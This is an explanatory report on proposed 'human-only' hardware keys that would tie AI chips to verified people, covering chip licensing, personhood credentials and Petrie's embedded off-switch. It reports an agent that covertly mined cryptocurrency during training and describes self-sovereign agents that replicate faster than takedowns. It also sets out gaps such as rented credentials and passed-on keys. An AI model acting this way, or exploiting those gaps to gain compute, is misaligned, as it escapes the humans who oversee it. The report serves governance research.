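# Human-only hardware keys for AI chips: can proof of personhood keep automated systems off compute?

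## What a human-only key is supposed to prevent

A human-only hardware key is a proposed safeguard to keep AI systems from getting computing power that no human is responsible for. The key is a secret stored in hardware, which an issuer would give only to someone who had proved to be a real person. Without it, an AI chip would not start or would not keep running. There appears to be no complete published design. There are a handful of forum sketches, some proposals from a member of the US Congress, and a larger body of work on the separate parts.

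### AI chips and who buys them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the matrix arithmetic behind modern AI, multiplying and adding large grids of numbers very quickly. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. Many of these chips descend from graphics processing units, and much of the writing about them calls them "GPUs". Developers use them for training, which sets the numbers inside a model by processing huge amounts of data, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. "Compute" means processing capacity, whether counted in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations.

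Companies buy most of these chips, and they buy in bulk. Nvidia reported in November 2026 that data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue, or about 93% by the calculation in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). According to the research group Epoch AI, four or five customers accounted for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

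The users of AI chips often don't own them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the compute they used as of early 2026, mostly from those same large companies. An Epoch AI analyst's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. The typical buyer of AI chips is a corporation, so if only humans were allowed to buy them, a particular person would have to hold the key on the corporation's behalf.

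The control goes on chips because software and data are easy to copy. Once a model leaks, anyone can duplicate it at almost no cost, and no authority can recall the copies. A chip is an expensive physical object that sits in one place and comes from a supply chain with very few points of entry. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes from this that a verification system would need the agreement of relatively few players. In his talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Bill Foster (2025), an Illinois congressman and physicist, counted six or eight countries that own the choke points, including the Netherlands for its lithography machines and Japan for its light-sensitive chemicals. He added that even if everyone had the most capable AI software, compute would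 still limit how many copies they could run.

That control is strongest before the sale. Foster also described a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and found in order, but that was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later. A check on the buyer would not have prevented this, which is why people keep proposing controls built into the hardware.

### What a key and a signature do

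A cryptographic key is a very long number, and the schemes that matter here use keys in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the matching public key freely. To sign a message, the owner's computer combines it with the private key to produce another number, called the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, and nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes without the private key.

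A chip licence is a direct application of digital signatures. In a comment on *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, a reader described the licence as a signed statement of a chip's hardware ID and the period for which it may run. Only the issuer's private key can sign this statement, but the chip can check it with just the public key and no internet connection. If the chip also holds a private key of its own, an inspector can confirm its identity by sending it a fresh random number and checking the signed reply.

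A valid signature proves that whoever made it had access to the private key, but not who or what that was. A person can lend the key, sell it, or store it where a program can use it, and the signatures will look identical in every case. "Human-only" therefore describes the key only when it is issued, and keeping it human-only afterwards requires other measures.

### Three meanings of non-human use

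People who want to keep automated systems off AI chips may want to prevent any of three situations: an AI system buying compute, an AI system operating with no responsible human, or a workload running unattended. A rule written for one situation can be useless or do serious harm when applied to another.

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction, already buy computing capacity, at least when it is rented. In March 2026 io.net, which runs a network of rentable GPUs, announced a service that lets agents obtain capacity without human intervention. The press release ran in The Green Sheet as *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026). Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, describes a similar market called Conway Cloud, which sells servers and model inference for stablecoins (digital money pegged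 to an ordinary currency) and requires no account, identity check or human registration. Conway's template for an agent includes a routine that monitors the agent's wallet, and the program stops when the balance reaches zero.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents have great difficulty opening bank accounts because they have no identity as natural persons. This is why cryptocurrency matters here, and it also favours the human-only key, since agents would struggle to prove personhood on their own. But both of these services rent out compute rather than sell chips, so a key that a seller checks only when selling hardware would not affect them.

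Operation with no responsible human is the case that worries safety researchers most. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that earns and spends its own resources and needs no continuing human participation. They set out four levels on the way there. At the lowest, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and the compute, and can end the whole thing by withdrawing them. At the next, the agent pays its own way, which requires that its expected revenue at least cover its operating cost:

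$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

Such an agent still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to someone's identity, and closing that account can disable it however much money it has. At the third level it can copy itself to new machines, and it survives if new copies start faster than anyone shuts old ones down:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

An agent at the fourth level also rewrites its own tools and strategies as conditions change.

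These two inequalities show most clearly what a human-only key could accomplish. If every new host needed a verified person, copies would start more slowly and each would cost more. If permission to compute also expired unless that person renewed it, abandoned copies would stop without anyone having to find them. An imperfect key could still have both effects if it hindered copies enough. It is less certain how urgently such a key is needed. Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, but in April 2026 they saw limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. In tests from 2025, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that several skills needed for self-replication were improving, though only in controlled and simplified settings. The skills it tracks include obtaining compute.

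An AI agent that buys compute may still have a responsible human behind it. It may rent a server on the instructions of a person who pays the bill and answers for the result, and one of the researchers interviewed in MIT's *3 Questions* expects agents to make purchases and negotiate deals on people's behalf. Chips obtained by humans can also be used without human direction. In March 2026, Axios reported in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* that a research team affiliated with Alibaba had unexpectedly caught an agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation during training. The team would presumably have passed any check on the buyer, but no human was directing that use of the chips during the attempt.

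That leaves workloads that run unattended, which are nearly everything AI chips do. Epoch AI divides large owners' use of the chips into cloud rental, in-house AI laboratories, and AI inside products, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Meta's and Google's users. Nobody approves each advertisement, and long training runs continue overnight and through weekends without an engineer present. Even someone who types a question into a chatbot doesn't control the chip that computes the answer or know where it is. A ban on unattended computing would therefore make almost every use of AI chips illegal.

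A workable rule has to allow unattended workloads and target AI systems that buy compute and systems that nobody is responsible for. This is harder to enforce than a rule requiring a person at the keyboard, because a person's presence can be observed, while nothing in a computation shows whether anyone is responsible for it.

### The nearest published proposals

In 2025 a contributor to an online forum proposed GPUs that would run only approved models. The manufacturer or an international agency would keep the list, much as Apple approves apps for its store. Each GPU would need regular contact with a central server, and after a deadline the authorities would remotely disable older, unrestricted chips. Approved models would be "tool" systems such as chatbots or protein-folding programs, not agents. A critic replied that nobody knows how to tell whether a model is safe, that people have usually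 found ways around blacklists, and that a chip cannot detect whether a matrix multiplication serves an AI system or something else, because the operation is the same. The proposer answered that imperfect protection is better than none, and that the approved model could be sealed inside the hardware and output only text or pictures.

The sealed design addresses the point about matrix multiplication, because the chip would check which program is running and could ignore the arithmetic. But it does not prevent agents, because ordinary software outside the chip can take a chatbot's text output, act on it and feed the result back in, and that loop is most of what makes a chatbot an agent. A human-only key is instead meant to verify the person responsible for the chip. The critic's objection therefore doesn't apply at the sale, but it does apply to any later check of whether the verified human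 is still directing the work.

Two LessWrong posts focus on the mechanism that locks the chip. *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* proposes that AI chips disable themselves unless a regulator periodically sends a "green light". Owners would have to show an auditable chain of custody (a record of everyone who has held the chip) and allow inspections, some of them random. Cloud customers above a certain size would face know-your-customer checks, which banks use to establish who a client is and who stands behind the client. Nothing else in the post comes closer to a test of whether the user is a person. Its author would probably skip audits for a firm with 16 H100s, since a firm with 140,000 is so much more dangerous. That exemption is sensible if the concern is giant training runs, but it would leave a self-funding agent that needs only a few chips unaudited. One reader objected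 that the regulator would hold a kill switch over critical infrastructure, and the author replied that each country could run its own agency.

*Crypto-fed Computation* goes further. It describes hypothetical chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic keys and that stop or slow sharply without them. In one version, the maker builds a set of locks into each chip, and each key opens one lock, once, for a fixed number of operations. In another, the chip has a digital wallet and spends a token for every batch of work. A government agency, the hardware provider or a company's own security team could supply the keys. The post doesn't require the supplier to be human, so in the wallet version an agent with money could buy tokens to keep its own chip running. Conway's agents already keep themselves running in roughly this way.

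Of these authors, only Foster deals with both identity and chips. In his May 2025 talk he asked for a secure digital ID for every American who wants one, mainly to fight impersonation and fraud. He also wanted AI chips to prove their location. A trusted device in the data centre would send each chip a challenge, and a signed reply within 10 microseconds would place the chip within about a mile, because light travels only about three kilometres in that time and the signal has to go there and back. Finally, he wanted time-limited licences. At start-up, a chip would use a trusted timer to check that its licence was still valid, and owners might have to renew every six months. Several countries would share the power to issue licences by splitting the signing key, for instance so that any four of six could act together. Reuters judged licensing more technologically complex than location checks.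 The talk treats digital identity and chip location as separate topics, as does an interview with S&P Global (2025) from the same month.

Foster never makes the ID a condition of the licence. His licences are meant to stop smuggling to countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and to give governments a regular occasion to ask large operators what they are doing. If a chip's licence renewed only when a verified person presented an ID, the result would be very like a human-only key, but Foster does not propose this combination. It would also turn an ID that is optional for Americans into a requirement for every chip holder, in the US and abroad.

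Legislation has so far focused on location rather than licensing. As introduced, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require location verification in exported AI chips, while Foster says licensing was only to be studied. A House committee passed a looser version in March 2026 that lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In December 2026, language from the act went into the annual defence bill (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with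 fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). No published bill or paper seems to tie a chip's operation to proof that its holder is human.

### What would have to hold

For a human-only key to do its job, five things have to be true.

1. The buyer is human. Foster's digital ID, or some other proof of personhood, would serve here, though a corporate buyer would need a named person to stand in for it.
2. The key stays with that human. None of the published sketches deals with a verified person who passes the key on.
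3. The human directs the use. This is where the point about matrix multiplication applies, and where the Alibaba-affiliated team's agent would have slipped through.
4. Someone notices breaches. Chain-of-custody records, inspections and location checks all help, but they are better at finding a chip that has moved than a chip that has changed masters without moving.
5. A noticed breach stops the chip. Expiring licences are the main candidate.

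The first three conditions prevent misuse, and the last two can stop it if any of those fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. The buyer is human, keeps the key and directs the use in about 73% of cases (0.9³). Detection and shutdown together stop 81% of the remaining 27%, leaving about 5% of chips running for something no human answers for. If detection works only 10% of the time, that share rises to about 25%. Deliberate evasion would push the share above both figures, because someone who wants to divert a chip will look for the weakest condition.

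## Proving that a buyer is a real person

A seller could check that a customer is human by asking for a passport, but would also learn the customer's name, age and nationality. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, and it need not reveal which person. Issuers usually give each person only one credential. Research on anonymous credentials goes back to the 1980s, but *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gave the idea its current framing. Its 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, and the paper is about fake accounts on websites rather than chips. It uses "person" to mean a human being, so a corporation doesn't qualify, even though the law treats it as a person for many purposes.

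The design relied on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could neither pass as a person offline nor break strong cryptography. The cryptography also depends on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, have no fast solution.

### From enrolment to the till

A person first enrols with an issuer, which could be a government office, a company or a charity. The issuer needs some evidence from the physical world. Tobin South, one of the paper's authors, told MIT that applicants would have to appear in person or have an existing relationship with the government, such as a tax number. A passport also works, because its holder went through an in-person process to get it.

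The issuer then checks whether this person has enrolled before. With passports, the issuer looks up the passport number in a list of numbers already used. It can record that a number has been used without recording which credential it issued for that number. With fingerprints or irises, the issuer has to search the patterns of everyone already enrolled for a similar one, which is harder and produces more errors.

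If the applicant is new, their phone creates a pair of keys. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys. Each person may have only one key on the list.

The holder could sign a message with the private key when making a purchase, but the signature would reveal their public key. Every seller would see the same key, so sellers could compare records and track the holder's purchases. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the holder convince a seller that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

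An example with a red ball and a green ball shows how this is possible. The balls look identical to a colour-blind man, and his friend wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and brings them out again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

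With a personhood credential, the customer proves the statement "I know a private key that matches one of the public keys on the issuer's list". The seller learns that the customer is on the list, but not which key is theirs. Such proofs are already fast enough to use in a shop. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes a scheme in which a phone proves in under a second that it holds a valid government credential.

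Credentials also have to expire, or holders have to confirm them from time to time, because phones get lost or stolen. An issuer that protects privacy by keeping no link between a person and a credential can't tell which one to cancel when that person reports a loss. Adler and colleagues suggest short validity periods, so that a lost credential soon stops working.

### Enforcing one per person

A proof of membership alone would let one person buy a thousand chips, because each purchase would look like another anonymous member of the list. The holder's phone therefore also computes a code from the holder's secret $s$ and the seller's name:

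$$c = H(s, \text{seller})$$

Here $H$ is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The code is called a nullifier. The same person always produces the same code at the same seller, so the seller keeps a list of codes and refuses any that has used up its allowance. Another seller gets a different code from the same person, and the two sellers can't tell that they share a customer.

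The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the secret used to compute the code belongs to a key on the issuer's list. Otherwise a customer could invent a new secret for every purchase. The secret itself must be long and random. If the code were computed from a passport number instead, a seller could compute the code for every possible passport number and look for a match.

The code limits purchases at each seller, but not across the whole market. Porcelli describes the same problem with website visitors: someone who visits three sites counts once on each, and nobody can correct the total without linking the sites. Likewise, a person limited to one chip per seller could buy ten chips from ten sellers. The sellers could fix this by all putting the same name into the code, such as "AI chips", and sharing their lists of used codes. They could then see all of one anonymous person's purchases.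 That loss of privacy seems reasonable for a control on chips, especially since a buyer has to give a delivery address and some form of payment anyway.

The number of issuers matters too. If a seller accepts a set of issuers $I$, and issuer $i$ allows each person $k_i$ purchases, then the number of purchases $N$ that one person can make there is limited by

$$N \leq \sum_{i \in I} k_i$$

Porcelli derives this bound for website visits, assuming that every issuer is honest and that each person enrols only once with each. With three issuers that allow one purchase each, a person could buy three chips from one seller, or 30 from ten sellers that don't share a list. That could be plenty for a self-funding agent.

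### Three ways to establish that someone is new

Everything above assumes that the issuer can tell a new applicant from one who has already enrolled. Adler and colleagues identify three methods, which can be combined: identity documents, body measurements, and vouching by other people.

An identity document proves that a state has registered someone and believes the record to be unique. The European Union is probably the best place to try checking buyers this way. Its law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital wallet by December 2026, and the identity data in the wallet must be unique within that state. Natural persons and legal persons have separate data sets, so a seller could require the buyer to be a human.

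The wallets can't yet enforce a per-person limit. According to Porcelli, they must let the holder keep several pseudonyms with the same service and delete them at will, so a service can't tell a returning customer from a new one. EU officials think a pseudonym with a fixed limit will be necessary in the long run, but the idea is still only at the discussion paper stage. The reference app also leaves zero-knowledge proofs switched off. For now, Porcelli proposes instead that a registered issuer check the wallet and sign a limited batch of tokens without seeing them. The holder can then use the tokens anonymously.

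Some passports and national ID cards contain a chip with signed data that a computer can check. Many American identity cards don't, so remote checks rely on photos or video, which AI can fake. The state also decides who gets an identity document and can take it away. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues. Refugees are especially likely to have trouble getting or keeping a credential that depends on one.

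World ID is the largest project to use biometrics instead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it, and Tools for Humanity is the company behind it. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, explains that World ID's spherical scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to check that they are a unique human before issuing a credential.

Such a system can wrongly reject a newcomer by mistaking them for someone already enrolled, or it can fail to recognise someone who is enrolling again. Wrongful rejections become more common as the register grows, because the system compares every newcomer with everyone in it. Daugman (2005), in *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, found less than one false match in 200 billion comparisons of different eyes at reasonable settings. At that rate, a register of 18 million people would wrongly reject fewer than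 one newcomer in 11,000, and a register of 8 billion might reject up to 4%. Face recognition produces far more false matches. At a common benchmark of one false match in 1,000 comparisons, a newcomer to the register of 18 million would appear to match 18,000 other people.

Repeat enrolments are harder to prevent. In a 2013 evaluation, NIST, the US standards agency, found that some iris systems missed fewer than 1.5% of matches when searching 1.6 million people with a single eye, and about half as many with both eyes. Deliberate evasion raises the rate. In *BioBind*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested people who changed their appearance to enrol again, and 1.8% of attempts succeeded. That test used faces, so it is weak evidence about World ID's iris scans. Issuers still have to limit attempts, because at that rate someone would have an even chance of a second credential after 39 tries if each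 attempt were independent. In BioBind, enrolment staff supervise each scan and limit the number of tries.

Enrolment can also fail even when the matching software is right. If one person has two enrolments in progress at once, both searches can correctly find no match, and the issuer may then grant two credentials. BioBind rejects a search result if the register has changed since the search. Wang and colleagues could not tell from World ID's published protocol whether World ID has the same safeguard.

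World ID has grown quickly but unevenly. It had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks* reported 10 million by January 2025. By April 2026 the company counted about 17.9 million, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), but only about 1.1 million of them were in North America, home to the largest buyers of AI chips. Several governments have restricted its data collection, saying it broke local law, and some have since lifted the restrictions. Biometric Update also reported a digital rights activist's complaint in February 2026 that the project's success in Latin America rests on dubious grounds. Nearly everyone has irises to scan, but an applicant also has to live near an Orb, in a country that allows it.

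Vouching works without a state or a scanner. A system starts with a few trusted members, who might have met in person, and newcomers join when enough existing members vouch for them. The main attraction is that members share control. But a vouch proves only that others claim to know this person, and someone with several separate circles of friends could collect a credential from each. People with few connections may not get one at all. Porcelli cites an old result by the computer scientist John Douceur that a system without some central authority can never rule out Sybil attacks, in which one actor poses as many people. Vouching is therefore a poor basis for a strict limit on chips.

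It may still be useful as a supplement. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines credentials from trusted authorities, which attest that someone is unique, with credentials that people issue to one another, which record reputation and real-world contact. The paper defines proof of personhood as private but convincing evidence that a participant is "a real, unique, and reputable human". A proof can also include verified details such as age or employer.

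Their framework defines what an ideal system would guarantee and gives efficient constructions that achieve it. The guarantees include resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood (a verified person stands behind the proof) and unlinkability (nobody can connect the same person's activity in different places). This is an advance on the informal list of requirements from 2024. But the proofs rely on what the issuer attests, so they can't correct for an issuer that enrolled the same person twice. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action*, which describes a demonstration with the same two kinds of credential, allows companies, universities and communities to act as issuers. Each would confirm uniqueness only among its own people, so a chip seller that accepted many issuers would have only a very loose limit per person.

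Government documents look like the most practical starting point for chips. They cover most of the likely buyers, and governments already regulate who may receive advanced chips.

### Nvidia's queue for graphics cards

Nvidia has already rationed hardware to people it considered genuine customers, without any personhood credential. In February 2025 it revived Verified Priority Access for two scarce graphics cards, the RTX 5090 and RTX 5080. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia brings back scalper-beating Verified Priority Access program* gives the prices as $1,999 and $999, with no reseller markup. Applicants had to be in the United States and have an Nvidia account created before 30 January 2025. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's Verified Priority Access draw system returns* says those selected could buy one card each, but Nvidia didn't disclose how many cards it had set aside.

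The date fell about three weeks before the announcement, so nobody could respond by opening a batch of accounts to improve their chances. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Nvidia also planned to look at applicants' "region, configuration, games, and app usage". A reseller's unused accounts would presumably have looked different from a gamer's.

This is a precedent for a per-customer limit on processors, but the limit applied to accounts rather than people, so someone with two old, active accounts might have received two invitations. Nvidia also learned much more about its customers' habits than a zero-knowledge proof would have revealed, but less about whether each was a distinct human. Game-playing is weak evidence of humanity now that AI agents can operate a computer. Checking account history is useful against resellers who want to buy quickly, but an agent, or a person working for one, could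 build up a history over several months.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Like any signature, a valid proof at purchase shows that somebody's credential was used. It doesn't show who will use the chip, on whose behalf the holder is buying, or whether someone paid the holder to buy it. Porcelli accepts this limitation for websites. A site can't tell a proof the holder has rented out from one they have lent to their own software, and only the per-person quota limits either. The design deliberately lets a program act within its owner's quota, so an AI agent using a willing person's credential would pass.

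Per-person limits do make renting credentials more expensive. Adler and colleagues point out that when people have only one credential each, fewer are for sale, and anyone who sells theirs gives up something they may need. How much that helps depends on the price of the chip and the credential's other uses. Someone who never intends to buy an AI chip loses little by using their allowance to buy one for somebody else.

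A personhood credential also hides who its holder is, which matters more for chips than for websites because a human-only key is supposed to make sure that someone answers for the computing. As Adler and colleagues acknowledge, a person harmed by an AI agent can sue whoever is behind it only if that person is identifiable, and the credential alone doesn't identify them. The seller can refuse to deal with the same code again, but has no name to give the police. A chip scheme would probably need a sealed record linking each code to a name, which a court could order opened. That would violate one of the 2024 paper's two basic requirements, that nobody can trace a holder's activity even if issuers and service providers work together.

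### Who decides who counts

The privacy objections depend on who runs the system. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warned that whoever controls where Orbs go would gain a global means of tracking and profiling people. It also expected hostile states to try to compromise the devices or acquire World IDs covertly. World ID's designers reply that they split iris data into fragments held by different parties, so no single party can read it. Wang and colleagues note that this protection assumes most of the parties are honest and all of them follow the protocol. Tools for Humanity has published the Orb's design, although Adler and colleagues say this doesn't fully settle whether any particular device is trustworthy.

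World has its own cryptocurrency, and Torpey found that some of the first financial firms set to try its new identity check for Zoom calls had also bought the token, directly or through their crypto arms. The 2024 paper warns in general terms about such ties. Its authors include OpenAI staff, and it discloses that Altman co-founded both OpenAI and Tools for Humanity and states that it does not endorse World ID. If World ID became a condition for buying AI chips, a company co-founded by the head of OpenAI, one of the largest users of compute, would help decide who else could buy them.

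To counter the concentration of power, Adler and colleagues mainly propose having several issuers, so that people who distrust one can use another. They also recommend audits, open-source software and collecting as little data as possible. However, each additional issuer lets a person hold another credential, as the formula above shows. To limit exclusion, they suggest keeping credentials optional for basic services, but this would help little here because a human-only key works only if it is compulsory.

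State-issued credentials also raise concerns about government surveillance and control. A government that runs the issuer in Porcelli's system, or obtains its records, can see who holds proofs of personhood and how often they collect more, though not where they use them. A full zero-knowledge version would hide that information too, but the government could still revoke the underlying identity, a power Porcelli says remains even in the ideal design. On a website, revocation would block someone's access to a page. If a chip needed a current credential to keep running, a government could shut down a person's computing by cancelling their identity document for reasons unrelated to AI.

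## Locking a chip to its holder's key

Cancelling a person's credential can shut down their chip only if the chip still depends on that credential after the sale. Designers could require a human-only key once at purchase, once when the chip first starts, or repeatedly while it runs. These designs differ most clearly when a chip passes to a new holder.

### What each lock still controls after resale

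In the simplest design, the seller verifies the buyer's personhood credential only at the time of sale and hands over an ordinary chip. This needs no new hardware. Nvidia's queue for graphics cards came close to this design, but used accounts instead of credentials. If the buyer then resells the chip, only a sales record remains, which might help an investigator who later finds the chip in the wrong hands.

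With one-time activation, a chip leaves the factory locked and works only after the buyer's key signs an activation request. This makes unsold chips much less attractive to thieves and leaves a record of which key activated each chip. But an activated chip works for anyone, so a second owner doesn't need a key. The maker could instead require the original key at every start-up, but the seller would then probably include the key in the sale, as people do with cars.

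A usage licence that the key holder must keep renewing still restricts the chip after resale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes these licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of work, after which the chip stops or slows, much as in *Crypto-fed Computation*. It suggests them, for example, for exports to countries with a high risk of theft or re-export, since a stolen chip is worth little to someone who can't renew. A buyer also needs someone the issuer accepts to renew the licence. The buyer could do this after passing a personhood check, or the seller could keep renewing for a fee, in which case the issuer may never learn about the resale.

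Nvidia already sells renewable licences for virtual GPUs, which let several users share one physical chip. According to Nvidia's *About GRID Licensing Reference*, an unlicensed virtual GPU starts at full capability and then gets steadily worse. Its display drops to three frames a second, and it loses access to CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programs rely on. The licences exist to make customers pay, so they presumably don't have to withstand an attacker with a laboratory.

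*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that, for AI chips in general, a national regulator or treaty body set quotas of operations and issue the licences. The regulator or treaty body could refuse to renew a licence because of current risks, the holder's legal status or a breach of safety rules, but the criteria do not include whether the holder is human.

### Petrie's off-switch, step by step

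Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a circuit-level design for renewing a chip's permission to run. The design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" among the parts of the chip that do the computing, and each block lets its part work only if it has recently received permission. Petrie chose this kind of dead man's switch because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection.

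Renewal takes five steps:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number for use only once.
2. The chip passes the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator, probably through the chip's owner.
3. The authoriser uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature fits, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
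5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

If a block has received $n$ licences since it was switched on, each worth $g$ operations, and has carried out $u$ operations, its allowance is

$$A = ng - u$$

and it halts when $A = 0$. The allowance is a number of operations rather than a length of time, so an "hourly" licence would cover roughly what the block can do in an hour.

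The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a chip that is unplugged and shipped to a new owner needs a new licence immediately, however recently the old owner renewed. But a chip keeps its allowance if someone else takes control of it while it stays powered on in its rack.

The nonce prevents an owner from saving one licence and using it forever. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block took two licences a day for five years, they would use about $3.7 \times 10^{13}$ nonces. The chance that a new 128-bit nonce matches any of them is about $10^{-25}$. The block holds only a public key, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret that would help forge a licence.

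Each block controls a simple function the chip needs. For example, a block might sit at a junction and send data left if an address begins with 0 and right if it begins with 1. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the junctions, on a chip whose features are smaller than most circuit-editing tools can resolve. Petrie's design largely reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once.

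The blocks take up very little room. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, each block has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Petrie mainly imagines an opponent that is a secret project with $1 billion, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. A self-funding AI agent would have far less money but would also need far fewer chips.

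### What remains unbuilt

This design exists only on paper. Chip designers would have to fit the blocks into a new accelerator, which usually takes years, and new chips take even longer to replace old ones. The blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty one could stop a legitimate customer's work. Outsiders would also need reasons to trust the factory, so Petrie suggests auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for changes.

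The authoriser's private keys are another weak point. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign.

A faster version might work on existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposes adding licences through an update to firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Existing chips could potentially support this within a year if they have three fairly common features: verifying new firmware, refusing to return to an older version, and keeping protected data when the power is off. However, a skilled attacker with physical access may need to defeat only one mechanism instead of thousands.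 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly concludes that hardware enforcement is more robust but slower to arrive.

### Making the signer a verified human

Petrie does not specify who should authorise a chip, beyond mentioning national regulators and countries that have signed an agreement. The design does not require a human to approve a renewal, so a regulator could automate the whole process. The additions below are a reconstruction of what a human-only version would need, not a published design.

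Locking a chip to its buyer would mean replacing the regulator's public key in each block with the buyer's, but the factory builds that key into the circuitry before anyone knows who the buyer will be. The maker could write the key in later using antifuses, tiny connections that can be made only once. Petrie avoids antifuses in the main design because someone could write in the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. Antifuses would also tie a chip to its first owner permanently, unless the maker included spares for later owners.

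It would be more practical to require two signatures. The holder signs a request, and the authoriser checks it before signing the licence:

$$\text{request} = \text{Sign}_{\text{holder}}(\text{chip ID},\ \text{nonces},\ \text{time})$$

$$\text{licence} = \text{Sign}_{\text{authoriser}}(\text{nonce},\ \text{allowance})$$

The authoriser would need a register linking each chip to its holder's public key, with the first entry made at the sale after a personhood check. The holder's private key would have to be stored in a device that signs only when someone touches it, and the authoriser would need an attestation that the device is genuine. For a resale, the new owner would prove personhood, both owners would sign, and the authoriser would update the register. Each holder would also need at least one verified deputy to cover illness, holidays and lost keys, though every deputy is another person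 who could pass control to someone else.

The chip would check only the authoriser's signature. Only the authoriser's procedures would require a human, so a government could tighten the rules without replacing any chips. But an authoriser could also stop asking for the holder's signature, through carelessness or a change of policy, and every chip would keep running.

### Keys that need a touch

The holder's half of this scheme is already on sale as a security key, a small device that holds a private key and signs when its owner touches it. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, has joined with IBM and the identity company Auth0 to use these keys to approve AI agents' actions. In a post written with Yubico, Kaul of IBM Consulting explains that IBM's agents carry out routine work automatically. When an agent proposes something risky, such as a $500,000 transfer to a named supplier, Auth0 sends a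 description to the responsible person, who can approve it by tapping a YubiKey.

The YubiKey 5.8, which Yubico (2026) released on 21 July, makes such approvals easier to build. A conventional login key proves who is opening a session, and an agent with the user's permissions can then take hundreds of actions. The new firmware can sign a particular action instead, although this feature is still a preview for developers. Yubico's *Code and connections* reports that several teams at a hackathon used it to require a tap before an agent could move money or change a database. A chip's licence requests could presumably use the same feature.

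A touch on a hardware key doesn't by itself identify who approved an action. W3C (2025), which sets technical standards for the web, defines a "test of user presence" as a yes-or-no check that can't recognise a fingerprint or ask for a PIN. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, therefore overstates what the touch alone shows when it presents it as proof that "a specific, physically present human" approved an action. Fingerprints and PINs belong to a separate step, user verification, which shows that the same user approved each time. Even then, W3C notes, one "user" may be several people who share a PIN or have each enrolled a fingerprint on the same device.

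Touching the key is also a common way to signal consent. W3C's definition of consent includes reading and understanding the prompt, but the key cannot check either. The signature also does not show whether the person decided independently. They might be following instructions from an employer, or from an AI agent that pays them.

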